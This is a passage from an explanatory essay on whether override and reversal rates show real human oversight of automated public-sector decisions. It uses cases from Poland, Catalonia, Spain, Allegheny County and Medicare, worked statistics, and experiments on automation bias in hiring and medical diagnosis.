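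Advisers couldn't fix some faults with the override, because it let them change one person's profile but not question where the ministry had drawn the boundaries between profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the ministry had fitted the formula to assumptions it made in advance rather than to the results of its analysis. It had aimed to put about 60 per cent of jobseekers in the second profile and 20 per cent in each of the others, and later changed the targets to 70 and 15 per cent. The government withdrew the system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against it on data protection grounds.

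### Prisoners in Catalonia

Catalonia's prisons use a program called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will commit another violent crime or break the terms of temporary release. Staff normally interview each prisoner every six months and enter their findings, and the program rates the risk as low, medium or high. The rating informs decisions about temporary release, transfers and parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that 750 people worked with the program daily, including about 100 "validators" who decided whether the rating fitted the information colleagues had entered.

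Jordi Camps, a senior official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decision matched the program's "in 95% of cases, if not more". This is much weaker evidence than the Polish figures because it is an estimate rather than a count of decisions over a stated period.

Catalonia has published some evidence about whether its ratings were right, which Poland's reversal figures don't show. According to a 2014 official report, RisCanvi rated 77 of every 100 reoffenders as medium or high risk (its sensitivity) and 57 of every 100 non-reoffenders as low risk (its specificity). (AlgorithmWatch misreports the first figure as the share of higher-risk prisoners who reoffended.) An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82 per cent of the program's predictions of reoffending were wrong.

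Those percentages are consistent if about 11 per cent of prisoners reoffend. Out of 1,000 prisoners, 110 would then reoffend and the program would flag 85 of them. It would also flag 383 of the 890 who don't reoffend, so 383 of its 468 flags, or 82 per cent, would be false alarms. If validators changed 5 per cent of all ratings, and every change correctly removed a false alarm, they would remove 50 false alarms and leave 333.

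That doesn't prove the validators were careless, because a medium rating expresses a probability, and nobody can know in advance which of the 468 people will stay out of trouble. The data are also old and limited. The Eticas Foundation points out that the only detailed official study covered 410 prisoners, all on temporary release in 2010. The prison service has since changed the program several times.

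A more recent audit by the firm Dribia, using data from 2015 to 2020, found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality. But Euronews (2024) reports that the program failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. A validator who knew this could have raised an individual rating, but discovering it required comparing many prisoners' ratings with what they later did.

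More reversals wouldn't necessarily help prisoners. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, considers it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials. If so, officials who overruled it more often might keep more people in prison.

A low reversal rate can also coexist with many missing assessments, because validators can't overrule a rating that doesn't exist. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, and that 5,785 of them had no valid risk assessment at the time, because theirs had expired or nobody had done one.

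### Spain's one-way override

Spain's interior ministry has run VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of repeated domestic violence, since 2007. After a woman reports abuse, a police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system produces a risk level that determines how much protection the police give her. Officers may raise the level but not lower it.

The New York Times reported in 2024 that, according to officials, the police accepted the system's risk scores about 95 per cent of the time. That is the same rate as in Catalonia, but these officers had a narrower power. They could raise a score that was too low but could not lower one that was too high. The rule makes sense if missing a dangerous man is much worse than protecting a woman who turns out not to need it. It also means that the reversal rate gives no information about scores that were too high.

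The newspaper also described a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed. The system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Those deaths show that a low score could be disastrously wrong, but they don't establish what an attentive officer could have known when each woman made her report.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

To find out whether reviewers recognise mistakes, researchers need cases in which they know the computer was wrong. A technical fault produced such cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls from people who suspect child abuse or neglect. Since 2016 a program has given each report a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. Staff consider the score and the caller's account, then decide whether the county should investigate. For the highest scores, they need a supervisor's approval not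 to investigate.

For a time the program calculated some of its inputs incorrectly, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. Researchers later calculated the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The staff could not see the correct score, but they had the caller's account and could look at the family's records themselves. The Allegheny result is therefore more encouraging about reviewers who have their own information than about those who see only what the computer used.

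Staff also made a difference when the program worked as intended. Researchers compared four years of staff decisions with what the algorithm would have done alone. The algorithm would have sent Black children's cases for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children's. Staff reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, they said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what the score left out. The narrower gap does not prove that each changed decision was right, because some of the children whose cases staff closed may have needed help.

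### Judges who depart from risk scores

American judges have more independence than any of these reviewers. In many places, a program estimates the risk that a defendant released before trial will miss court or commit a crime. The judge may disregard the estimate, and no manager counts how often judges do so.

In a 2023 study of bail decisions, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts that it didn't have, and to overreact less to striking events. Because researchers can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, the study compared judges who handled similar cases but differed in whom they released.

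Two judges could each depart from the program in 200 cases a year, one improving the decisions and the other making them worse. An average reversal rate would hide that difference. If a court told both judges to override the program less often, it would prevent some of the second judge's mistakes but also some of the first judge's corrections.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is more favourable to judges. Staff gave the judge a risk assessment in only some cases. The assessment did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and following it automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge's own. The two studies covered different places, programs and ways of measuring accuracy, so neither settles how judges in general compare with algorithms.

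Judges may also disagree with a program about what a decision is for. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied risk assessment in sentencing in Virginia, where judges tended to be more lenient towards young defendants than the program recommended. Young people reoffend more often, so a program that predicts crime gives them high scores, but many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy. The researchers found that introducing the assessments brought no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. The judges' leniency counts as error if the only aim of a sentence is to prevent crime, but the law usually gives sentences other aims too.

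### Winning on appeal

Appeals produce much higher reversal rates. Medicare Advantage plans are private health insurance that the US government funds for older and disabled people. For many treatments, the patient's doctor must first ask the insurer for approval. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, insurers decided nearly 50 million such requests in 2023 and refused 3.2 million wholly or partly. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and 81.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

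People appealed about 374,000 refusals and won about 306,000 of those appeals, while more than 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. The insurer changed its decision in 82 per cent of the appeals but in only about 10 per cent of all refusals. Both figures are correct, so an insurer and its critics could each cite the one that supports their case.

The first appeal goes to the insurer, where a different reviewer reconsiders the refused request. If the insurer refuses again, the case goes to an independent body. The reviewer on appeal can approve the treatment and often has more medical evidence than the insurer had at first, so some reversals correct an incomplete application rather than a bad decision.

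Some insurers use algorithms to help decide requests, but these figures do not separate automated refusals from human ones, so the 82 per cent success rate is not the algorithms' error rate. It is not the error rate for refusals in general either, because patients and doctors choose which ones to appeal. When federal inspectors examined a sample of refusals from June 2019, they found that 13 per cent of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

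### Who did the counting

| System | Period | Reviewer's power | Recorded result | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | First half-year, 2014 | Adviser could change the profile, with written reasons | 0.6% changed | Labour ministry, from its software |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Not stated | Validator could decide on a different risk level | 5% or fewer differed | Official's estimate |
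| VioGén, Spain | Reported in 2024 | Police officer could only raise the risk level | About 5% changed | Officials, speaking to a newspaper |
| Allegheny County | During a fault after 2016 | Staff could depart from the score, sometimes with a supervisor's approval | Staff followed wrong scores less often | Outside researchers |
| Medicare Advantage | 2023 | Insurer's reviewer, then an independent body, could approve treatment | 81.7% of appeals won, about 10% of refusals reversed | Insurers, reporting to the government |

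In most of these cases, the people who counted reversals also ran the system or made the decisions. This affects what the figures include, though it doesn't make them false. The Polish ministry counted a change only when an adviser overrode a finished profile, so it missed changes advisers made by choosing different answers. Advisers also avoided overrides partly because the ministry logged them. The Allegheny researchers learned more from a smaller set of cases because they could compare each score with the one the program should have produced.

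## Whether the reversal rate measures real oversight

The Polish labour ministry could count overrides because its software already logged them. Any agency whose system stores both the computer's answer and the final decision can calculate a reversal rate with almost no extra work. But the rate depends on both how often the system is wrong and what the reviewers do, and an agency that knows only the rate can't tell how much each contributes.

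### Why regulators ask for it

In a 2019 post, the British regulator repeated the EU guidelines' warning against "routinely" applying automated recommendations, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). An organisation that can't give one example of an output its reviewers changed will struggle to show that they have any influence. Uber had this difficulty in the Amsterdam appeal court, which noted that the company had no examples to offer.

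The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's 2025 draft describes counting rejected outputs as a simple method that can be a "starting point for further investigation". The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists override frequency and the error detection rate as examples of performance indicators that organisations should review periodically and report to management.

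A reversal rate of zero is strong evidence that oversight isn't real, provided the reviewer has seen enough cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on AI in software security, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing, regardless of the written procedure. But if 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who has seen 50 of them has a 36 per cent chance of having met no errors, so a perfect reviewer could easily have a rate of zero. After 500 outputs, that chance is about one in 24,000.

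### Three offices with the same rate

Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the hit rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers change) and *f* the false reversal rate (the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change). Wrong outputs that reviewers change make up *p* × *h* of the total. Correct outputs make up 1 − *p* of the total, and reviewers change a share *f* of those. Adding the two gives

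reversal rate = *p*·*h* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

The agency's records give the reversal rate, which is the left-hand side of the equation. The three quantities on the right-hand side are unknown, so very different offices can have the same rate. Each of the three invented offices below reviews 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and reverses 200, a rate of 2 per cent.

| Office | Wrong outputs | Hit rate | False reversal rate | Reversals | Wrong decisions after review |
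|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewers | 200 | 100% | 0% | 200 | 0 |
| Poor system, overwhelmed reviewers | 2,000 | 10% | 0% | 200 | 1,800 |
| Good system, mistaken reviewers | 200 | 0% | about 2% | 200 | 400 |

The mistaken reviewers miss all 200 errors and reverse 200 correct decisions, so their office would make half as many mistakes without them. The overwhelmed reviewers correct some errors, but 1,800 people still get the wrong decision.

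An auditor who read each office's 200 reversed files would identify the mistaken reviewers, because the computer had been right in every case they reversed. The audit would not distinguish the careful reviewers from the overwhelmed ones, since both had good grounds for every reversal. To tell those two apart, the auditor could check a random sample of 100 from the 9,800 outputs that each office left unchanged. The auditor would expect to find no errors in the careful office's sample, about 18 in the overwhelmed office's and about two in the mistaken office's.

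The EDPS's checklist covers both kinds of file by asking organisations to record and analyse every override and to audit a set share of decision logs, for example 10 per cent, including positive and negative outcomes. An agency that analysed only its overrides could miss 1,800 uncorrected errors and conclude that its review was well run.

### Which cases reach a reviewer

When reviewers see only the decisions that people challenge, the reversal rate also depends on who complains. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. The appeal form is long and hard to find, so only 40 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 10 who were correctly refused. If the reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they reverse 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent.

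The agency then writes a shorter form and prints a telephone number on every refusal. Now 90 wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 210 who were rightly refused. The reviewers again make no mistakes and reverse 90 of the 300 decisions. The reversal rate drops to 30 per cent, although 50 more people receive what they are owed. A newspaper that compared the two rates might conclude that the reviewers had become harsher.

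The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), advises organisations to monitor the outcomes of reviews that people request, because regular changes to decisions may point to a fault in the system. They don't prove one, since a system that makes few mistakes can still have 80 per cent of appeals succeed. The number of appeals is also an unreliable measure. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may not appeal because they don't know the procedure or fear that a complaint will count against them. It recommends testing whether people can use the appeal process and checking that someone new re-examines the case.

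Selection also happens before anyone complains. A fraud model might send reviewers 1,000 claims out of 10,000, leaving them no chance of finding a mistake in the other 9,000. If the system underpaid some of those 9,000 claimants, even a perfect review of the flagged claims would not help them.

Reviewers can also select the sample themselves by reading some files and skipping others. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports on automated recruitment in Britain, describes a tool that marks candidates green, amber or red. The hiring manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button.

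An overall reversal rate would hide the fact that the manager never reverses a red rating. Suppose the tool rates 200 candidates green and 800 red, and the manager turns down 40 of the green ones after reading their answers. The manager has changed 4 per cent of the tool's recommendations, which looks like evidence of independent judgement. But the rate is 20 per cent for green candidates and zero for red ones, who have the most to gain from a review. Publishing a separate rate for each outcome would take almost no effort and would reveal the problem.

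### What the log records as a change

A log may also count trivial edits as reversals. If reviewers at a housing benefit office change 200 of 10,000 draft decisions, but 150 of those changes correct a postcode or soften a sentence, only 50 affect anyone's money, and the true reversal rate is 0.5 per cent. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens avoids this by counting cases where the reviewer rejects the outcome, or changes a yes to a no or a no to a yes.

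That definition works less well for amounts. An official who raises a payment from €300 to €310 when the claimant should get €600 has changed the output but corrected little of the error. An agency could record the size of each change and check some of the new figures, though this takes more effort than counting reversals. Officials can also influence an output without the log showing it, as Polish advisers did when they chose a jobseeker's answers to get the profile they wanted.

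### What happens when the rate becomes a target

A manager who worries that review is nominal might require every official to reverse at least 2 per cent of outputs. An official who is short of reversals at the end of the month can then look for a harmless file to change. The target does not require the change to be correct, so the office could meet it with the mistaken reviewers in the table.

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, explains why pressure to reverse more often is a poor substitute for better review. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses it to separate an overseer's *sensitivity*, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, from *response bias*, the readiness to report an error on given evidence. A reversal target mainly changes response bias, because the official sees the same payslips as before but needs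 less evidence to report an error.

Suppose an official catches half of all errors and wrongly reverses 2.3 per cent of correct outputs. In the theory's standard model, a less cautious official with the same sensitivity would catch 84 per cent of errors and wrongly reverse 16 per cent of correct outputs. If 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, the cautious official makes about 325 reversals and the less cautious one about 1,740. The less cautious official corrects 68 more errors but also wrongly reverses over 1,300 more correct outputs, about twenty for each additional error caught.

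That trade might be acceptable if each false reversal only briefly delayed recovering an overpayment, but not if each one cut off a correctly granted benefit. Either way, the agency should choose the trade openly rather than make it by accident when it sets a staff target.

Measuring reviewers' overall accuracy instead of the reversal rate wouldn't solve the problem. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that simple accuracy measures often confuse sensitivity with response bias. In an office where 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, an official who approves everything without looking is right 98 per cent of the time.

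Targets other than a reversal rate can also damage review. According to the EDPS, Robodebt's performance targets prioritised the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without properly checking them. An official given both a daily decision target and a minimum reversal rate could meet them by making quick, arbitrary changes.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks that designing and explaining the monitoring carefully can help keep it from discouraging reviewers. It also suggests telling reviewers how accurately they handle outputs. An agency could follow this advice by showing officials their own results privately and reporting only team figures to managers, but managers would then take longer to notice an official who approves everything.

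### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

Suppose an agency's system makes 500 errors in 10,000 outputs, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, with no false reversals. They make 400 reversals and miss 100 errors. The next year they make only 200 reversals. The agency may have improved the system so that it makes 250 errors, and reviewers still catch 80 per cent of them and miss 50. Or the system may still make 500 errors, and the reviewers, exhausted, catch only 40 per cent of them and miss 300.

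These explanations can also be true together. The EDPS notes that overseers become less vigilant when they rarely meet an error. If the repair halves the errors to 250, but the hit rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent because reviewers now expect correct outputs, they make 150 reversals and miss 100 errors. The repair saves reviewers some work, but as many claimants receive a wrong decision as before.

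A rising rate is no easier to interpret. New training may have helped reviewers find more mistakes, or a software update may have introduced more. The EDPS's checklist treats a frequent need for intervention as a sign of a badly designed system that should not go into use until someone has dealt with the risks. An agency therefore shouldn't celebrate a high rate, but it also shouldn't discourage reversals while the bad system is still running.

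### Planting known errors

An agency can measure the hit rate directly by placing wrong outputs among real cases and counting how many the reviewers change. Airports already do this with software called Threat Image Projection, which adds realistic but fictional threats to X-ray screening at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposes a similar test called mystery shopping, in which an organisation repeatedly introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers spot them.

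Ana's agency could take a closed claim, change the names and add a February payroll total containing two months' wages. The test file would have a score of 82 and include payslips that explain the double wage. An official who restores the benefit passes. The agency would have to ensure that the file could not stop a real payment. It would also have to ensure that an official who calls the employer reaches someone who can confirm the late payday, because otherwise the test would penalise the most conscientious officials.

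The number of planted errors depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a hit rate near 80 per cent, a margin of 10 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, the usual formula gives

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 61.5

so the agency needs about 62 planted errors. If reviewers catch 50 of the 62, the true hit rate probably lies between about 71 and 90 per cent. Halving the margin to 5 points takes about 246 planted errors. These numbers are for the office as a whole. Measuring each of 20 officials to within 10 points would take 1,240 test files, which is one reason to be careful about ranking individuals on a handful of tests.

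The same exercise should include correct outputs, or an official could get a perfect score by reversing everything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends matched cases without flaws when testing automated checkers, and the idea is easy to apply to people. False reversals need a larger sample because they are rarer. To estimate a false reversal rate near 2 per cent to within one percentage point, an agency would need about 750 correct cases. These could be ordinary files that an expert has checked. The precision matters because, in an office with 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, a one-point change in the false reversal rate affects 98 decisions, compared with two for the same change in the hit rate.

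With both rates in hand, the recorded reversal rate becomes much more useful. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the share of outputs that are wrong:

*p* = (reversal rate − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*)

Suppose tests show that reviewers reverse 80 per cent of wrong outputs and 0.5 per cent of correct ones. A reversal rate of 2 per cent then implies about 189 errors in 10,000 outputs. Reviewers would have caught about 151 of them, missed 38 and wrongly changed 49 correct outputs. This estimate is sensitive to the rate at which reviewers reverse correct outputs. If that rate were 1.5 per cent, the same records would imply only about 64 errors.

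The main weakness of these tests is that the errors people invent for them may be easier to find than the ones a system makes. An official can notice that a file gives a claimant's age as 212 without understanding payroll dates. Past mistakes that appeals or audits have exposed make better test material, although they leave out faults that nobody has found yet.

Reviewers who know about the tests may also concentrate harder than usual, so the measured hit rate would overstate their performance if the tests later stopped. The EDPS sees this extra attention as part of the benefit. Its checklist recommends regularly planting anomalies to keep operators attentive, provided that the anomalies do not harm anyone or make the operators' own work worse.

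### Second reviewers, random files and time

A blind second review, unlike a test with planted errors, doesn't require anyone to know the right answer in advance. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which a second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision, from a parallel one, in which two people decide independently without seeing each other's answer. The parallel check is better for measurement because the second reviewer can't copy the first.

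If two reviewers check the same decisions independently, their results can help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 60 errors in 500 decisions, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 30 of the second's 50, which suggests that the first catches about 60 per cent of errors and that there are about 100 in all. Together they found 80, so around 20 remain. This assumes that every reported error is real and that one reviewer's chance of spotting an error doesn't depend on whether the other did. If neither reviewer knows that employers sometimes pay late, both will miss cases like Ana's and the estimate will be too low.

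Blind review is inefficient when errors are rare. In an office where 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, 500 decisions contain only about ten errors, too few to measure a hit rate well. A variation that takes less work, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests for some decisions, is to have reviewers record a judgement before seeing the computer's output. The agency making the decisions can then see how often reviewers abandon their own judgement in favour of the computer's output, but not whether they were right to do so.

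The Dutch regulator suggests mixing in random people whom the algorithm did not select, to find errors outside the flagged group. Reviewers then know that receiving a file is not itself evidence against the person. If they carefully check 300 random unflagged files and find no errors, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that errors affect no more than about 1 per cent of the unflagged group, which could still be 90 people in a group of 9,000.

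These checks can burden people who have given no cause for suspicion, so reviewers should start with documents already on file. The EDPS also says that audits of past decisions come too late to prevent the harm they uncover, and that people outside the sample may never learn of a mistake. It recommends more frequent sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The ICO adds that spot checks don't satisfy a person's right to ask for human review.

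Time per case is easy to record and mainly useful for ruling out careful review. An official who approves a 40-page file in fifteen seconds can't have read it carefully, but a file that stays open for twenty minutes may not have been read at all. Averages can also mislead. A hiring manager who spends ten minutes on each of 200 green candidates and five seconds on each of 800 red ones averages about two minutes per candidate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would compare the median review time with the time available. In this example the median is five seconds, which would expose the quick rejections.

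### Counting repairs as well as reversals

If twelve of Ana's colleagues win their objections, the agency can record twelve successful reversals without changing the late-payday rule. The reviewers then seem to perform better the more often the rule goes wrong. If the agency instead measured whether reversals lead to repairs, the twelve cases would count as one unfixed fault.

The agency would need to record the cause of each reversal, group cases that share a cause, and note whether anyone changed the system. The EDPS recommends this kind of root-cause analysis after failures. Some mistakes, such as a single mistyped figure, don't call for a repair, so the recurrence rate is more informative than the number of repairs. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* includes the recurrence rate among its measures. A manager can also close a ticket without fixing the problem, but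 will find it harder to hide the same mistake when it recurs.

The time required is easiest to compare in a hypothetical office that spends 15 minutes on each of 10,000 decisions a year, or 2,500 hours in total.

| Measure | Amount of work | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded error test | 62 wrong files, each taking an hour to prepare | about 78 hours |
| Blind second review | 500 decisions | 125 hours |
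| Random unflagged cases | 300 files | 75 hours |
| Time per case | Reading existing logs | a few hours |
| Reversals that lead to a repair | Half an hour to trace the cause of each of 200 reversals | 100 hours, plus the repairs |

All five would add about 15 per cent to the office's review time, and the test files with correct outputs would add more. An agency that couldn't spare that much time could begin with the logs and the 62 wrong files. These would add about 3 per cent and address the most serious doubt about its reviewers.

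Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe obstacles besides staff time in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* Checklists take few resources but may approve oversight that doesn't work, while experiments need specialist skills and their results may not apply elsewhere. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by running experiments when a checklist gives an unclear answer. It also notes that some decisions have no agreed right answer. An agency can establish what Ana earned in February, but two reasonable people may disagree about whether a job applicant is a good leader. For that kind of decision, a reviewer's hit rate measures how often they agree with whoever wrote the answer key.

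### What the rate can settle

The reversal rate is decisive when an agency also has an independent estimate of how often its system is wrong, because reviewers can't have corrected more errors than they made reversals. If an audit finds that 10 per cent of outputs are wrong and reviewers change 2 per cent, they correct at most a fifth of the errors, however well trained or diligent they are, and at least 8 per cent of final decisions are still wrong.

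A very high reversal rate also means that the system or its reviewers often make mistakes. If reviewers change 40 per cent of outputs, either the system gets at least a fifth of its outputs wrong or the reviewers wrongly change at least a fifth of the correct ones. Someone should find out which before the system processes many more claims.

Comparing reviewers can be informative if the agency assigns cases at random. Two officials who each receive 1,000 random files from the same pool should face about the same number of errors. If one reverses 120 outputs and the other reverses ten, the gap almost certainly comes from the officials. The gap doesn't show who is right, but an auditor now knows whose files to compare.

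### Measuring the other powers

A reversal rate counts Ana's court victory in November the same way it would have counted a correction in March. To measure the power to pause, an agency could record how often a reviewer examined a case before the payment stopped, and how many days people waited if nobody did. Ana waited 36 days for a caseworker's signature. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes regular drills to time how long it takes to stop a whole system. A benefits agency might announce that a payroll file is corrupt, then measure how long the overseer takes to stop the automatic suspensions while keeping payments going.

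A drill shows that the switch works and that staff can find it, but not whether an official would be too afraid to use it during routine work without an instruction. The EDPS's checklist addresses that fear with a formal "stop-the-line" authority that operators can use without reprisal. An agency could check for reprisals by looking at what happened to officials who stopped the system and turned out to be wrong.

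Compensation gets less attention. The EDPS's checklist has no item on compensating people for their losses. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* comes closest, with a measure of how satisfied people are with the relief they receive. A more direct measure would be the share of documented losses the agency has repaid and how long repayment took. For Ana, that share would be €0 of €310. This measure would still miss people who kept no receipts or didn't know they could claim.

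Escalation leaves a better record if officials report faults through a channel that logs them. The checklist includes documented escalation procedures, but an agency can have a good procedure that nobody uses. It would learn more from the share of reports that received a substantive answer by the deadline, and from how long each confirmed fault stayed in the system. Zero reports would be as ambiguous as a low reversal rate, because the system may have no faults or officials may have given up reporting them.

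## What experiments show about reviewers catching errors

Experimenters routinely plant wrong or unfair outputs among the cases participants review, which agencies rarely do, so they know which outputs are errors. Participants are free to reject any output, so a lack of authority can't explain the errors they let through.

### Professionals choosing whom to hire and fund

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and played a game in which they decided how much of an investment's proceeds to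 return to a lender. Participants earned more if the person they hired was good at sums, or if the person they lent to repaid generously.

One group chose without a model. Another saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The third group's model used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told this group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

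Participants given the discriminatory model followed it as readily as others followed the fair one, and rated it just as fair. But neither group followed its model closely. Even when a model clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, little more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The discriminatory model shifted choices towards Germans despite a reversal rate of 45 per cent, because a weak influence on each decision adds up over some 5,700 of them. An agency that looked only at the reversal rate would be wrongly reassured. The rejections did not improve the choices either. Lenders with the discriminatory model got back about 110 points for every 100 they lent, but would have got back 120 if they had always followed it. The models had learned from these same applicants, so the gap would probably be smaller with new ones. Participants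 who chose alone did no better than chance, which suggests they had little basis for telling a good recommendation from a bad one.

Without a model, participants tended to favour women. The fair model removed that preference, but German participants still preferred Germans. The discriminatory model's effect on women is less clear. A 2024 conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the model turned the preference for women into discrimination against them, but in the longer report's detailed analysis, this appears mainly among male participants.

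Gaudeul and colleagues later interviewed 13 of the professionals and report that the interviewees saw their role as representing their employer, and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Putting the employer first could be a motive for accepting unfair recommendations at work, but it can't explain the experimental results, because no participant's employer had a stake in the game.

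### Four minutes for five CVs

A biased system had far more influence in an American hiring experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people recruited online four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was not qualified for the job. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control how biased these were.

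For well-paid jobs, participants who saw no recommendations chose mostly white candidates 49 per cent of the time. That share rose to 90 per cent when the system recommended only white candidates and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only non-white ones. When the system had a milder bias, which the researchers based on tests of real language models, participants reproduced its bias almost exactly.

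In a hiring experiment, most participants went along with a system that recommended candidates of only one race, which is about as obvious as bias can be. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, nevertheless says in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people willingly accepted the bias unless it was obvious. Distrust also gave little protection, since even participants who called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the system recommended only non-white ones.

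Some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, similar to those in workplace bias training. Taking the test seemed to make them about 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The American participants may have followed the system more because doing so had no downside for them. Their candidates were equally good, so no single choice was wrong, and the discrimination appeared only across many choices. The European professionals chose between applicants who differed, and their pay depended on the result. Neither experiment shows which difference mattered most.

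The four-minute limit may also have mattered, but every participant had the same limit. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) offers some evidence from a real recruitment platform, where recruiters who searched by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the algorithm's, and fairer still when they deliberated more. But nobody assigned recruiters to deliberate more, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

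### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical experiments can come closer than hiring experiments to measuring a hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers change. This is because a pneumonia diagnosis is either right or wrong, while reasonable recruiters can disagree about the best candidate.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

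Training in AI doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), physicians could choose to consult an AI's advice. According to Patel's newsletter AI-Rx, half of them received ChatGPT suggestions with errors inserted in three of the six cases. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who received error-free suggestions. Every physician had received AI training, so the trial doesn't show how much worse they would have done without it.

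Both studies compare wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the gap exists because correct advice helps. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, also measured how well clinicians did without AI. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat hospital patients who were short of breath because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician handled three cases without AI and six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system hid the wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

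The results below cover conditions for which the AI's prediction was nearly always wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments they missed | Unneeded treatments they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Each decision was whether to treat, so the 50 per cent is roughly the share of the AI's errors that clinicians caught. Wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points, but clinicians working alone were also wrong 38 per cent of the time, so they would have missed many of the AI's errors even if they had ignored it completely. To catch much more than 62 per cent of errors, an organisation would have to make its reviewers better at the underlying task or give them better information.

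Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to normal but left missed treatments as common as before. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction about a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, which a hospital couldn't do with a new patient.

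### Officials who do not simply defer

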